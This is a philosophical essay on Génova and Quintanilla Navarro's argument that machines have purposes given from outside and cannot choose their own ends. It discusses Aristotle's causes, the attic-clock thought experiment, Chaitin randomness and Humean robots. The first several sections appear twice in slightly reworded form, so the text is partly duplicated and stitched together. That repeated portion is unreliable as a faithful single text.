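# Gonzalo Génova on finality and purpose in computational machines

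## The paper and its definition of a machine

"Discovering the Principle of Finality in Computational Machines" (2018) is a paper in the philosophy of technology by Gonzalo Génova, a software engineer, and Ignacio Quintanilla Navarro, a philosopher. They use "finality" to mean what a thing is for. They argue that parts moving under physical law make a machine only if someone designed them for a purpose, and that this purpose comes from outside the machine. Humans differ, they argue, because humans can set ends for themselves.

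### The authors and the paper's history

Génova teaches software engineering, and ethics for engineers, at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid. Expanded Reason's *Biography* of him lists a degree in telecommunications engineering (1992), another in philosophy (1996) and a doctorate in computer engineering (2003). Quintanilla Navarro is a philosopher of technology in the department of educational studies at the Universidad Complutense de Madrid. He wrote *Techné* (2012), a book on philosophy and the meaning of technology.

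The paper is connected to Génova's ethics teaching. In *Máquinas computacionales y conciencia artificial*, Génova (2016) describes many engineering students as believing that the experimental method is the best route to knowledge, and perhaps the only one. He looked for something in their own field that the method leaves out, and settled on the purpose of the things engineers build.

That essay replied to the Seville philosopher Juan Arana's book *La conciencia inexplicada* ("Consciousness Unexplained", 2015) and appeared in a special issue of the journal *Naturaleza y Libertad* on the same subject. Génova agrees with most of the book, including its main claim that natural science cannot explain consciousness. He disagrees mainly with what Arana means by "machine".

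He had already given a talk in May 2016 under nearly the title of the later paper, with "artefacts" where the paper has "computational machines". Slides for a seminar in Pamplona on 6 April 2017, Génova's *La abducción de la causa final*, list the joint paper as submitted to *Philosophy of Science* that March. It appeared in a different journal, *Foundations of Science*, 23(4), 779–794. The two authors also published a companion paper in 2018, "Are Human Beings Humean Robots?", which sets the same idea of a machine against David Hume's view that reason serves the passions. A Portuguese translation followed, Génova and Quintanilla Navarro (2022), *São os seres humanos robôs humeanos?*

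### Final causes, and Bacon's case against them

The phrase "principle of finality" is much older than computers. In *El principio de finalidad*, García López gives its usual Latin form, *omne agens agit propter finem* ("every agent acts for an end"), and discusses it for natural agents as well as for intelligent and free ones. Génova, however, is willing to give up purpose as a way of understanding nature, and insists on it only for free acts and what they produce.

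The principle draws on Aristotle's distinction between four kinds of cause. "Cause" here translates the Greek *aitia*, which is broader than the modern English word and covers anything that explains why a thing is as it is. Génova illustrates the four causes with a carpenter making a wooden table. The material cause is the wood. The formal cause is the structure, a flat top held level on legs, that makes the thing a table and not a pile of planks. The efficient cause is the carpenter's sawing and joining, which brings the change about and is closest to what people now mean by "cause". The final cause is the carpenter's purpose in making the table, such as having somewhere to eat.

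In the 2016 essay, Génova says that engineers work with the formal and final causes under other names when they design a machine's structure and purpose. He does not want to restore Aristotle's system as such, and he does not mind how many causes there are or what people call them.

Early modern science largely gave up final causes, and Génova uses Francis Bacon to represent that decision. In *De augmentis scientiarum* (1623), Bacon wrote that the search for final causes is sterile and, like a virgin consecrated to God, gives birth to nothing. His complaint is that the search produces nothing useful. Learning that rain falls for the sake of the crops, for example, doesn't help anyone predict rain or bring it about.

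Génova grants that Bacon may be right about what happens in nature, but he writes that purpose remains essential for understanding what *ought* to happen in an artefact. I think his argument depends on that "ought".

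## The paper and its definition of a machine

"Discovering the Principle of Finality in Computational Machines" (2018) is a paper in the philosophy of technology by Gonzalo Génova, a software engineer, and Ignacio Quintanilla Navarro, a philosopher. They use "finality" to mean having a purpose. They argue that parts moving under physical law are a machine only if somebody designed them for a purpose, and that this purpose comes from outside the machine. In their view, human beings differ because they can set their own purposes.

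### The authors and the paper's history

Génova teaches software engineering and ethics for engineers at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid. Expanded Reason's *Biography* of him lists a degree in telecommunications engineering (1992), another in philosophy (1996) and a doctorate in computer engineering (2003). Quintanilla Navarro is a philosopher of technology in the department of educational studies at the Universidad Complutense de Madrid. He wrote *Techné* (2012), a book on philosophy and the meaning of technology.

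Génova's ethics teaching is relevant to the paper. In *Máquinas computacionales y conciencia artificial*, Génova (2016) describes many engineering students as believing that the experimental method is the best route to knowledge, and perhaps the only one. He answers that the method leaves out the purpose of the things engineers build, which is part of the students' own field.

That essay replied to *La conciencia inexplicada* ("Consciousness Unexplained", 2015), a book by the Seville philosopher Juan Arana, and appeared in a special issue of the journal *Naturaleza y Libertad* on whether consciousness is intelligible. Génova agrees with most of the book, including its thesis that natural science cannot absorb consciousness. He disagrees mainly with what Arana means by "machine".

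He had already given a talk in May 2016 under nearly the title of the later paper, with "artefacts" where the paper has "computational machines". In the slides for a seminar in Pamplona on 6 April 2017, *La abducción de la causa final*, Génova lists the joint paper as a March 2017 submission to *Philosophy of Science*. It appeared in a different journal, *Foundations of Science*, 23(4), 779–794. The two authors also published a companion paper in 2018, "Are Human Beings Humean Robots?", which sets the same idea of a machine against David Hume's view that reason serves the passions. It exists in Portuguese as Génova and Quintanilla Navarro (2022), *São os seres humanos robôs humeanos?*

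### Final causes, and Bacon's case against them

The phrase "principle of finality" is much older than computers. In *El principio de finalidad*, García López gives its usual Latin form, *omne agens agit propter finem* ("every agent acts for an end"), and discusses it for natural agents as well as for intelligent and free ones. Génova needs a much narrower principle. He is willing to give up purpose as a way of understanding nature, and insists on it only for free acts and what they produce.

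The principle draws on Aristotle, who distinguished four kinds of cause. "Cause" translates the Greek *aitia*, which is broader than the modern English word and covers anything that explains why a thing is as it is. Génova illustrates the four causes with a carpenter making a wooden table. The material cause is the wood. The formal cause is the structure that makes it a table, a flat top level on its legs. The efficient cause is the carpenter's sawing and joining, which brings the change about and is closest to what people now mean by "cause". The final cause is the carpenter's purpose, such as having somewhere to eat.

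According to the 2016 essay, engineers design a machine's structure and its purpose, so they work with the formal and final causes under other names. Génova does not want to restore Aristotle's system as such, and he does not mind how many causes there are or what they are called.

Early modern scientists largely gave up final causes, and Génova uses Francis Bacon to represent that decision. In *De augmentis scientiarum* (1623), Bacon wrote that the search for final causes is sterile and, like a virgin consecrated to God, gives birth to nothing. He meant that the search isn't useful, because someone who learns that rain falls for the sake of the crops still doesn't know when it will rain or how to make it rain.

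Génova grants that Bacon may be right about what happens in nature, but argues that purpose remains essential for understanding what *ought* to happen in an artefact. Most of the argument's force comes from that "ought". A washing machine that floods the kitchen obeys the laws of physics just as a working one does, and nobody could call it faulty without some idea of what it is for. Génova also jibes that it is odd to call the philosophy that dispenses with final causes "mechanism", when nothing is harder to understand without a final cause than a mechanism. The jibe is weaker than the argument, because the mechanists borrowed from clocks the idea of parts moving other parts, and one can keep that idea without considering the clockmaker.

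A table has a given purpose, which its maker or a user assigned to it. The maker and the user may assign different purposes, as with the objects Génova mentions that end up as paperweights. An intrinsic purpose belongs to the thing itself, whatever anyone else intends. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, describes a long tradition of dividing the world this way, in which artefacts get their purpose from outside and organisms seem to have theirs intrinsically. For example, when a bacterium swims towards sugar, the sugar benefits the bacterium, and no one else's plan is involved. Choosing one's ends is a further step that the bacterium hasn't taken, since it never chose to need sugar.

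### The Solar System and the thermostat

Arana defines a machine as "every conjunction of material elements that carries out exclusively physical actions". He also cites, with apparent approval, his friend Martín López Corredoira of the Instituto de Astrofísica de Canarias, who defines a machine as a mechanical system, one in which the mechanical interaction of the components explains everything it does. Neither definition mentions design or purpose.

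Génova answers both definitions with one counterexample. The Sun and planets are material elements, and their actions are exclusively physical, so on either definition the Solar System is a machine. He thinks it obviously isn't one, because nobody designed it. But if a powerful alien civilisation had calculated the size of the Sun and the orbits of the planets, and put them in place so that life could arise on Earth, he says the Solar System would be a machine.

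The variation is more informative than the original example because the two Solar Systems could be physically identical. If only one of them is a machine, then whether something is a machine depends partly on its history, and we could not determine it even from a complete list of its present parts and forces.

Génova locates the purpose of an ordinary device in its maker and user. Arana had remarked that a thermostat does not realise that it is measuring temperature. Génova agrees, but adds that its maker and user do. He follows Arana in treating clocks the same way. The eighteenth-century materialist La Mettrie had asked whether the matter of a clock can tell the hours, and Arana replied that telling the hours is an interpretation of the clock's movement, a mental act outside the clock. Génova concludes that what a machine does is never exclusively physical, because it also serves a purpose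 that someone has set from outside.

The 2017 slides describe the working of a mechanical artefact as a system of physical actions, completely governed by the laws of nature, and at the same time a system of intentional actions that the maker designed. On this account, physics has no gaps for purposes to fill.

The two examples are not fully consistent, because Génova counts the user's purpose alongside the maker's for the thermostat but counts only design for the Solar System. Yet people have long used the Solar System as a clock. They told the time by the Sun, and astronomers used to find their longitude by timing the eclipses of Jupiter's moons. If a user's purpose were enough, the Solar System would already be a machine, without any aliens, and the counterexample to Arana would fail. The definition therefore has to require design, even though use can give a thing a purpose or change the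 one it had.

### Does the definition describe usage or prescribe it?

Génova claims some support from the Real Academia Española's dictionary. Its third sense of *máquina* is an aggregate of parts ordered among themselves and "directed to the formation of a whole", and he reads "directed to" as meaning purpose and design. This reading is generous, since the parts of an oak tree are also ordered among themselves and form a whole, and the entry mentions no designer.

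Courts have sometimes come closer to the definition he needs. In *Corning et al. v. Burden* (1854), the U.S. Supreme Court described a machine as a device or combination of devices "to perform some function and produce a certain effect or result". But patent judges deal only with inventions, so their wording is little help in deciding whether a planetary system is a machine. Nine years later, in *Burr v. Duryee*, the same court defined a machine as a concrete thing consisting of parts, without mentioning function.

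The definition also conflicts with a well-established usage. The philosopher Patricia Churchland has said that the brain is, in all probability, a causal machine, meaning that it moves from state to state depending on prior conditions. She is not suggesting that anybody designed it. Génova (2022) quotes her in *Semiótica, computación, mecanicismo y libertad* and responds that one may hold that intelligence is mechanical without holding that anyone designed it as a machine, citing the 2018 paper for this distinction. He says that a calculator obviously had a designer, whereas human intelligence, until someone shows otherwise, did not.

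So the definition fits one real usage of "machine" and excludes another. Génova and Quintanilla Navarro are fairly open about this in the companion paper. They list their definition of a computer among their assumptions, and say that "a machine without a predefined goal" is a contradictory idea and that people would have to invent a new name for it.

The definition may not matter much to the disagreement with Arana. Arana could use "machine" for every mechanical system and still grant that some of them have a given purpose, which a purely physical description would leave out. Génova says that fighting over words is not very sensible. The definition matters more when a conclusion depends on it. If "machine" means something with a given purpose, then "no machine can choose its own purpose" is true by definition, and we can't infer from it what engineers could build.

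### Cells, nanomachines and things without a known maker

Biologists readily describe cells as machines, or as containing molecular machines. Génova regards the phrase "natural machine" as a leftover from a time when most people believed God made the cosmos. The phrase makes sense if nature is an artefact, but without a creator it can only mean a mechanical system with no purpose, and he thinks it is misleading. He even has doubts about "system", because the word suggests that somebody arranged the parts.

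On his definition, an evolved cell is not a machine, which seems acceptable. But he calls it a mechanical system with no purpose, and a cell doesn't look like that either. Jaume Rodríguez (2010), in *Mecanicismo y finalidad en biología*, defends a notion of purpose on which organisms are autonomous systems that regulate themselves towards an equilibrium and can be characterised fully in mechanical terms. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* defends a related view, the organisational approach, which grounds biological purpose in the way a living thing maintains itself. If either view is right, there are purposes in nature that no maker gave and no organism chose. Génova's contrast between machines with given ends and humans who set their own has no obvious place for such purposes.

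A cell could also count as a machine if "design" were defined more loosely. The philosopher Luca Illetterati reports Daniel Dennett's view that living things have a design, which evolution produced without any intention. Génova has to reject this looser definition, since he holds that *someone* must have established a machine's purpose. He would therefore have to count a cell that a laboratory assembled to make insulin as a machine, but not an evolved cell with exactly the same chemistry. This case parallels the pair of Solar Systems, and anyone who accepted the conclusion there should probably accept it here.

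Some philosophers would drop the designer altogether. Sandrone and Lawler (2021), in *Ontología orientada a las máquinas*, draw on speculative realism, a movement that tries to think about things apart from their relation to human minds, to give machines an existence of their own. *The limits of the correlacionist approach to technological design* uses nanomachines, devices on the scale of molecules, to raise a similar objection to the "dual nature" view of artefacts. On this view, which Génova takes from the philosopher Peter Kroes, a technical object combines a physical structure with a function that people intend. He could reply that somebody still built the nanomachine for something. That reply seems good enough for most devices, but it becomes less convincing the more a device's makers have to find out afterwards what they have made.

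Whether a device is a machine depends on whether someone designed it, even when its maker is unknown, but not knowing the maker makes this harder to tell. Génova holds that, strictly speaking, there can be no empirical evidence of design, so no experiment could show that a strange object from an attic is a machine. He admits that engineers work out the purpose of unfamiliar devices every day, but he calls this guessing.

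This is hard to reconcile with his confidence about the Solar System. If experiments cannot reveal design, it is not clear how they could reveal its absence, and he does say that we might not want to rule out the aliens entirely. His verdict that the Solar System is "obviously" not a machine seems to rest on a background belief that nobody was around to build it. That belief is sensible, but it comes from what we know about the history of the universe, and we can presumably use such knowledge to argue for a designer as well as against one.

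The rest of the argument builds on this definition. As the 2016 essay and the companion paper set it out, it makes six claims:

1. A machine is a mechanical system that someone designed for a purpose. Being a mechanical system is not enough.
2. The experimental method deliberately leaves purpose out, so it cannot by itself tell us what a machine is.
3. To understand a machine, one has to know its purpose and its structure, which correspond to Aristotle's final and formal causes.
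4. Purpose and structure are not parts of the machine and exert no force on its parts, yet they explain how it works. Consciousness explains specifically human behaviour in a similar way.
5. The purpose of a machine, including any machine that runs an algorithm, is given from outside. Human beings can set their own ends.
6. Anything that could choose its own ends would therefore not be a machine, even if people had built it.

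## How a machine's purpose is known and what it explains

If a machine has to have a purpose, engineers need some way to find out what that purpose is. Génova argues that they can't discover it by experiment. He supports this with a thought experiment in his 2016 essay, published in *Debate sobre la inteligibilidad de la conciencia*, and he presented the same puzzle at a seminar in Pamplona the following year.

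### The device in the attic

Someone finds an artefact of unrecognisable shape in an old attic. They watch it closely and discover that it repeats a movement every 24 hours and one minute, so it looks like a clock. Génova has no quarrel with the method so far, since a regular movement is just the sort of thing that observation can establish. But he sees at least three possibilities for what the maker intended:

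- The maker wanted a 24-hour cycle, and a defect makes the device run slow.
- The maker wanted a cycle of 24 hours and one minute, and the device works perfectly.
- The maker wanted something that has nothing to do with the cycle, which is an accident or a side effect. Perhaps the device was a decorative gift, and its accuracy never mattered.

Génova says no imaginable experiment could decide between these. In his view, the only way to know is to ask the maker, which includes reading the instruction manual.

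A slow 24-hour clock and a perfect 24-hour-and-one-minute device make exactly the same movements, but only the clock is faulty, so watching the movements can't reveal the fault. Génova concludes more generally that engineers can't do quality control on a machine without knowing what it should do. Génova and Quintanilla Navarro apply this to computers and go further, saying that a computer that fails to compute as expected is not a true computer. That seems too strong, since a broken clock is still a clock, which is why its owner takes it to be repaired.

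Génova is right that calling something faulty takes a standard that physics doesn't supply, but it is less clear that the standard has to be somebody's intention. Doctors say that a heart is failing when it pumps too little blood, without assuming that anyone designed it. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* reviews a popular theory that the heart's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured hearts. Some philosophers extend the theory to tools. On their view, for example, projectile points are for killing animals because people kept copying the ones that did. The example of the attic device may be persuasive partly because the device seems to be one of a kind, with no known history of copying, which leaves the maker's intention as the obvious standard.

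### Can evidence settle what a thing is for?

In reverse engineering, engineers work out how an unfamiliar artefact functions and what it is for, so that they can improve or imitate it. Génova concludes that the experimental method, in the strict sense, is not enough for this and that engineers must also interpret intentions, which is why he calls the result a guess.

In his 2017 slides, Génova connects this guessing with abduction, the American philosopher Charles S. Peirce's term for reasoning back from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. If all the beans in a bag are white, and there are white beans on the table, we may suppose that they came from that bag, though they may have come from elsewhere. Peirce would then deduce what else we should observe if the hypothesis is true, and look for it. He wanted a good hypothesis to be testable by experiment, to explain the surprising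 facts and to be economical to investigate. Génova thinks that hypotheses about purpose fail the first requirement, because experiments can neither verify nor falsify them, and he wonders whether Peirce had only efficient causes in mind.

But the hypotheses about the attic device can be tested by opening it. A dial with 24 divisions or a lever for adjusting the speed would favour the slow clock. The gears could be even more informative. If one wheel turns exactly once a minute and, through other gears, drives a wheel that turns once every 1,441 minutes, at least one wheel in the train must have a multiple of 131 teeth, because 1,441 is 11 × 131 and 131 is prime. A 24-hour clock doesn't need such a wheel, and it is hard to believe anyone would cut one by accident. Background knowledge also helps. Few people have any use for a cycle of 24 hours and one minute, whereas a cycle of 24 hours and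 50 minutes, about the length of a lunar day, would suggest a tide clock.

Historians use evidence like this to reject proposed purposes as well as to suggest them. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, Dennett (1990) describes the *cerce*, a device that medieval masons used somehow to build cathedral vaults. The architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc thought it was a movable piece of staging. John Fitchen later argued that it would have been too weak when extended, and that this use would have left irregularities that the vaults don't have. He concluded that it was an adjustable template. Dennett's other example is the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. Calculations of its wheels' speeds showed that it would have accurately modeled the planets' motions as the Greeks understood them, and Dennett considers this proof enough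 that it was a planetarium.

One of Génova's examples seems to suggest the opposite. He imagines gelatinous aliens arriving in his living room after humanity has disappeared, and says they couldn't understand the chairs because furniture makes sense only to someone who knows the human body. That is probably true at first, but if the aliens dug up a human skeleton, they could see how it would fit in a chair.

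Asking the maker is also a less privileged way to learn a machine's purpose than it seems. A manual has to be interpreted, just as the machine does. Dennett imagines a bottle with a faded label that could read "for feeling faint" or "for peeling paint", and recommends finding out what the liquid does before drinking it. People can also be unsure of their own intentions. Dennett once umpired a baseball game and gave the thumb signal for "out" while shouting "safe". When the players asked which he had meant, he didn't know.

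Génova's account of science makes it harder to treat purpose as a special case. *Cuatro problemas de método científico-experimental*, which he wrote as Génova Fuster with González Martín, discusses why a cock crows at dawn. Observation shows that crowing and sunrise go together, but the claim that the growing light wakes the cock is a hypothesis that goes beyond this correlation. The paper adds that induction gives only probable results and that abduction is fallible but rational. By these standards, a well-supported claim about purpose has much the same standing as one about any other unobserved cause.

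One real difference is that an experimenter can keep the henhouse dark and see whether the cock still crows, but nobody can rerun the maker's decision with a different intention. Yet scientists investigate what caused the extinction of the dinosaurs, which nobody can rerun either. The attic example shows that a machine's movements alone do not reveal its purpose, not that physical evidence as a whole cannot. Génova could answer that he meant the experimental method in the strict sense, and this may be enough against students who think that experiments are the only source of knowledge. But then the limit he has found also applies to archaeology and much of geology, and isn't specific to purpose.

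### Does the maker decide?

Dennett also denies that the maker's intention settles what a device is for. He thinks the users decide that, and that the inventor is just another user, who usually knows more about the device but has no final say. Someone may try to build a new kind of alarm clock and produce something that is, at best, a paperweight. Turing and von Neumann's computing machine is a very good word processor, even though they might have disowned that use.

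Things that end up as paperweights are only a complication for Génova, since the maker's or user's intention still supplies the purpose. They matter more for Dennett, who relies on what a thing is good at. If an object would have pitted cherries badly, that counts against the proposal that it is a cherry-pitter. On this approach, the maker of the attic device could sincerely tell us that it was a clock, and we might still reasonably conclude that it is an ornament.

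But usefulness alone can't determine purpose. Dennett notes that an obsolete mainframe makes a fine anchor for a boat mooring, but no one would infer that its makers had boats in mind. And his failed alarm clock is a failure only because the inventor wanted an alarm clock. Artiga gives examples of objects that may not do what they are for. The nazar, an eye-shaped amulet, has the function of protecting people from the evil eye, which it cannot do if there is no evil eye. Electric bug zappers are for reducing the number of mosquitoes, although some evidence suggests that they increase it. If a thing's function were whatever it does well, neither object would have the function people say it has.

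Accounts based on intention have trouble with the opposite kind of case, where an object has a function that nobody intended. A totem pole may strengthen a group's identity without anyone having intended that, and anthropologists count this among its functions. Artiga's solution combines the two ideas. In a paradigm case of artefact function, people have reproduced things of that type partly because they had a certain effect, and someone who designs, makes or uses the object also intends it to have that effect.

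This seems closer to how people talk than either Génova's view or Dennett's. If the new owner of the attic device puts it on a shelf because it looks nice, most people would call it a decorative clock that runs slow, so they would still hold it to the standard of keeping time. This gives Génova some support, although the standard comes from clocks in general as much as from this particular maker.

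### Random and purposeless

In the companion paper, Génova and Quintanilla Navarro give a more mathematical reason for doubting that any method could detect purpose. While discussing the Turing test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a human by their answers, they cite the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's proof that no algorithm can always tell whether a sequence of numbers is random. They take "random" to mean "without purpose", and infer that no methodical procedure can distinguish purposeful from purposeless behaviour.

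In Chaitin's sense, a sequence is random if no program shorter than the sequence can produce it. The first million digits of π look random but aren't, because a short program can calculate them. Random sequences exist at every length, since there are 2ⁿ sequences of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than that. Suppose an algorithm could always recognise a random sequence. We could then write a program that goes through the sequences of length n in order and prints the first random one. This program would contain the recognising algorithm, whose length is fixed, and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write. For a large enough n, the whole program would be shorter than n bits, yet it would print a sequence that no program shorter than n bits can produce. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm cannot exist.

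The proof concerns compression and has nothing to do with purpose. A system's behavior can be compressible without serving a purpose, or serve one without being compressible. Astronomers can compress centuries of planetary positions into a few equations, yet Génova's argument about the Solar System depends on its having no purpose. A lottery machine draws numbers at random because its makers wanted it to. The companion paper mentions chess machines that include some randomness in their moves, and these still have a purpose. Calude, Kroon and Poznanovic make a related point about people, arguing that whether an agent's choices are random is independent of whether the agent makes them freely.

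Chaitin's result doesn't help with the device in the attic either. The device's movements are perfectly regular, so a very short program could print their times, whichever of the three hypotheses is true. Even an infallible test for randomness wouldn't help us choose between them. The movements fail to reveal the purpose simply because all three hypotheses predict the same movements.

The physicist Fernando Sols gives the argument at greater length in *Uncertainty, incompleteness, chance, and design* (2013). He defines chance as indeterminacy without design. Since nobody can prove in general that a sequence is random, he concludes that science can never establish the absence of design in nature. This conclusion depends mostly on his definition. Sols grants that chance can produce a pattern, and one of his two imaginary debaters says that a designer can fake the lack of one, so even a proof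 of randomness would not rule out design. The debaters know nothing of Chaitin's work, and Sols says that their debate would not have been very different if they had.

Sols also remarks that, strictly speaking, we can no more prove that an aeroplane was designed than we can prove design in evolution. Nobody doubts that aeroplanes are designed, because we know that engineers design them. But if we can be certain of this without strict proof, the lack of such proof is a poor reason to call our knowledge of purposes guesswork.

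### Explaining a clock without moving its hands

Génova also claims that a clock's purpose and structure explain it without exerting any force on its hands. He prefers to call them explanations rather than final and formal causes, because modern readers think of a "cause" as something that pushes, and may conclude that purpose and structure explain nothing because they exert no force.

What a machine's purpose explains depends on the question. A clock's minute hand is moving now because a wound spring is turning the gears, and the clock's purpose adds nothing to this explanation. The purpose does explain why the gears have the sizes they do, since somebody wanted the hand to go round once an hour. We also need to know the purpose to say whether the clock is running well.

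When purpose explains the sizes of the gears, though, it seems to do so through an ordinary efficient cause. Illetterati, in *Being-for*, points out that a goal comes later than the thing made to achieve it, so if the goal itself produced the thing, the future would be causing the past. The maker's intention avoids this problem because it anticipates the goal and comes first. The clockmaker's plan guided the cutting of the gears. Like the clockmaker's file, it no longer acts on the clock, but it helped produce it. So purpose doesn't push the hands of the clock, but someone's having that purpose is one of the reasons the clock exists.

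### Software as form

Génova thinks that computers show the same thing especially well. He writes that software is not physical and so cannot interact with hardware, yet no computer scientist doubts that it really influences what the hardware does. He explains this by saying that software is a formal cause, not an efficient one. In his view, software is the name we give to what happens in the hardware, an interpretation of the physical events.

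One objection is that a stored program is itself a physical state. In an ordinary computer, each instruction is a pattern of electric charges or voltages in memory. The processor reads the pattern, and the resulting signals switch some transistors on and others off, which determines what the machine does next. Programmers change what the machine does by changing the pattern, and this looks like efficient causation. Sols quotes the physicist Rolf Landauer's saying "information is physical" and takes it to mean that there is no information without a physical support.

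Génova could reply that the program is distinct from any of its copies. The same program can run on different kinds of hardware, and even on people. The companion paper quotes Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine, and describes the codebreaking teams at Bletchley Park as working in this way. A clerk and a chip that carry out the same procedure share a pattern, but no charges or voltages that could be the program. Dennett (2016), in *Artifactual selves*, similarly lists software with dollars and poems as abstractions that are made of no material but depend on material vehicles.

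Both sides can be right, because "software" can mean a pattern or a particular copy of it, and only a copy can have physical effects. But this distinction makes Génova's talk of names and interpretations look mistaken. If software were only our interpretation of the hardware, we could update it by thinking about the machine differently. "Formal cause" is the better description, as long as "form" means the actual arrangement of the memory. A table's form, similarly, is the arrangement of its wood, which allows it to hold up a plate regardless of what anyone calls it.

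### Mind and body

Génova hopes that this account of purpose in machines will help us understand the relation between mind and body. He agrees with Arana that Descartes's worst mistake was to treat mind and matter as separate things, when they are dimensions of one reality. The mind doesn't interact with the body under physical laws, any more than a clock's purpose interacts with its hands, but we cannot understand a human being without the mind. Consciousness, then, explains specifically human behaviour but does not cause it in the modern sense. Génova thinks this is also a clue to why nobody has explained consciousness, and that we should ask what it explains instead of looking for what explains it.

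The analogy avoids picturing consciousness as a ghostly part that pushes on the physical ones. However, the clock's purpose belongs to its maker and users, while a person's consciousness belongs to the person whose behaviour it explains. More seriously, the purpose explained the clock because the clockmaker's plan affected the metal. If plans explain what people do without ever causing it, then this plan didn't cause the clockmaker to cut the gears, and the example loses the causal link that made it convincing.

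Software suggests that a plan could have physical effects through a physical copy in the brain, as a program does through its copy in memory. Many philosophers would accept this account, but it would be awkward for Génova, who agrees with Arana that natural science cannot absorb consciousness. He would at least have to say what the physical copy leaves out.

In the companion paper, Génova and Quintanilla Navarro acknowledge that they leave the interaction of mind and body unsolved. They also criticise Dennett for treating freedom, in effect, as an illusion rather than something real that can influence human behaviour. They evidently want freedom to have such an influence, but it is hard to see how it could if a conscious decision explains what the body does and never causes it.

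## Given goals and self-chosen goals

In their companion paper, Génova and Quintanilla Navarro argue that a computational machine cannot have ends of its own, because it runs algorithms and an algorithm always serves a purpose that someone gave it. They acknowledge that computer scientists disagree on what an algorithm is. They quote Donald Knuth's definition of an algorithm as a finite sequence of rules that gives a sequence of operations for solving a specific type of problem, but they prefer Robin Hill's definition in the article *What an Algorithm Is*.

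Hill first defines an algorithm by its structure alone, as a finite, abstract set of commands that something could carry out mechanically. Hill then adds the words "accomplishing a given purpose", because an algorithm also does something for someone. Génova and Quintanilla Navarro say they agree completely, and their argument depends on the added words.

If someone filled a computer's memory with random instructions that happened to sort any list of numbers, Knuth's definition would seem to count them as an algorithm, since they solve a type of problem. Hill's would seem to exclude them, at least until somebody used them for sorting. Génova and Quintanilla Navarro say they did not invent the predefined goal and trace it to the tradition that Alan Turing began. But Turing's formal definition of a machine specifies only states, symbols and a table of rules, and it allows any table, even one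 that serves no purpose.

If the human brain worked entirely by following finite rules, it would still not be running an algorithm in Hill's sense, assuming that nobody designed it for a purpose. So "human intelligence is not algorithmic" could be true even if a computer could reproduce every human thought. Génova and Quintanilla Navarro go further and say that free behaviour is not computable. In Turing's sense, though, a sequence is computable if some machine could produce it, regardless of who built the machine or why. Any finite sequence is computable, because a program can contain the sequence and print it, and a complete record of one person's actions would be finite. An argument about purposes cannot show that free behaviour is uncomputable in this sense.

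### Chess machines and Humean robots

Génova and Quintanilla Navarro compare two chess machines, one whose makers want it to win and one whose makers want its opponent to learn and enjoy the game. The second machine therefore limits its own strength or plays partly at random. Losing is a failure for the first machine but may be a success for the second. Each machine has a goal that defines it, and the first cannot choose to lose, though it may fail to win.

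They call a machine like this a "Humean robot", meaning an intelligence that works out how to reach predetermined goals but cannot question them. The name comes from Hume's claim that reason is, and should only be, the slave of the passions. They take "passions" to mean desires and drives more than emotions.

When passions conflict, they suggest, we can combine them in a single function, such as a weighted average. Suppose someone wants to steal a watch but is afraid of arrest. For each possible action *x*, we could write

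U(*x*) = w₁D(*x*) + w₂F(*x*)

where D measures how well the action satisfies the desire for the watch, F measures how well it avoids arrest, and the weights w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of the two passions. Reason can estimate D and F, for instance by finding out how often the police catch watch thieves, and it can look for the action with the highest U. But it can't say that w₂ ought to be larger. There is nothing left for the will to decide either, since once the calculation is finished the person just has to start.

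The comparison with a machine is less exact than the name suggests. The chess machine and a Humean person both have fixed goals, since the person can't question their passions. But someone also assigned the machine its goal, whereas nobody designed the person's passions for a purpose.

### Three ways to be determined, or not

Génova and Quintanilla Navarro describe three ways behaviour can arise. In *hetero-determination*, what a thing does depends entirely on the stimuli it receives and how it processes them. A computer's processing rules come from its programmer, and a human being's come from genes, upbringing and surroundings. The traditional puzzle for this view is Buridan's ass, which stands midway between two equal piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either.

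*Indetermination* adds some chance, which saves Buridan's ass from starving between two equal piles of hay. Programmers have used randomness this way for decades. It makes behaviour harder to predict, but Génova and Quintanilla Navarro deny that it makes anyone free.

In *self-determination*, people determine their own actions. In the weaker version, they have a given final goal and choose how to pursue it and whether to pursue it at all. In the stronger version, they also choose their goals, including what kind of person to become. Génova and Quintanilla Navarro prefer the stronger version but think the weaker is enough for freedom. They accept that a computer might be able to choose the means to a given goal, as a chess program does with every move. But it would lack the option of giving up that goal, which the weaker version also requires.

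In his 2016 essay in *Debate sobre la inteligibilidad de la conciencia*, Génova illustrates the difference between given and self-chosen goals with two film characters. David, the robot child in Steven Spielberg's *A.I.*, searches for a mother's love because his makers programmed him to need it, and Génova thinks a machine could perhaps do that. Roy Batty, the artificial human in *Blade Runner*, asks why he is here and how long he has left, and refuses to do what his creator wants. Génova says that Batty cannot be a programmed robot. But although Batty rejects his orders, he mainly wants to live longer, and there is little sign that he chose to want this, any more than David chose to want a mother.

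### The derivation

Génova and Quintanilla Navarro summarise their argument in symbols. A stands for being algorithmic, H for behaving according to predetermined goals, and S for being self-determined.

A ⇒ H  
H ⇒ ¬S  
∴ A ⇒ ¬S

It follows that nothing self-determined is algorithmic. Génova does not claim to have proved that human beings are self-determined, only that if they are, they are not algorithmic machines. Something that is not self-determined need not be algorithmic, since physical laws might fix its goal-directed behaviour in a way that no Turing machine could compute.

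The derivation is valid as long as H means the same in both premises, which is doubtful. Hill's definition guarantees A ⇒ H if H means only that someone gave the thing a purpose. But H ⇒ ¬S holds only if H means that the thing cannot reject that purpose. A couple may have a child so that someone will take over the farm, and the child may become a dentist. The child had a given purpose and was free to ignore it. If H means being unable to reject a given purpose, A ⇒ H needs an argument that nothing running an algorithm could reject its purpose as the child did.

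Génova and Quintanilla Navarro would answer that an algorithm, by definition, "cannot question its purpose, because it would cease to be an algorithm", in the English wording of *Are human beings humean robots?* (2018). They say that a washing machine that can decide to stop washing is no longer a washing machine, and that a robot that can select its own goals is no longer a robot, even if it is still an electronic device. In their view, if people ever built a free artificial being, it would be free because it was more than a computer.

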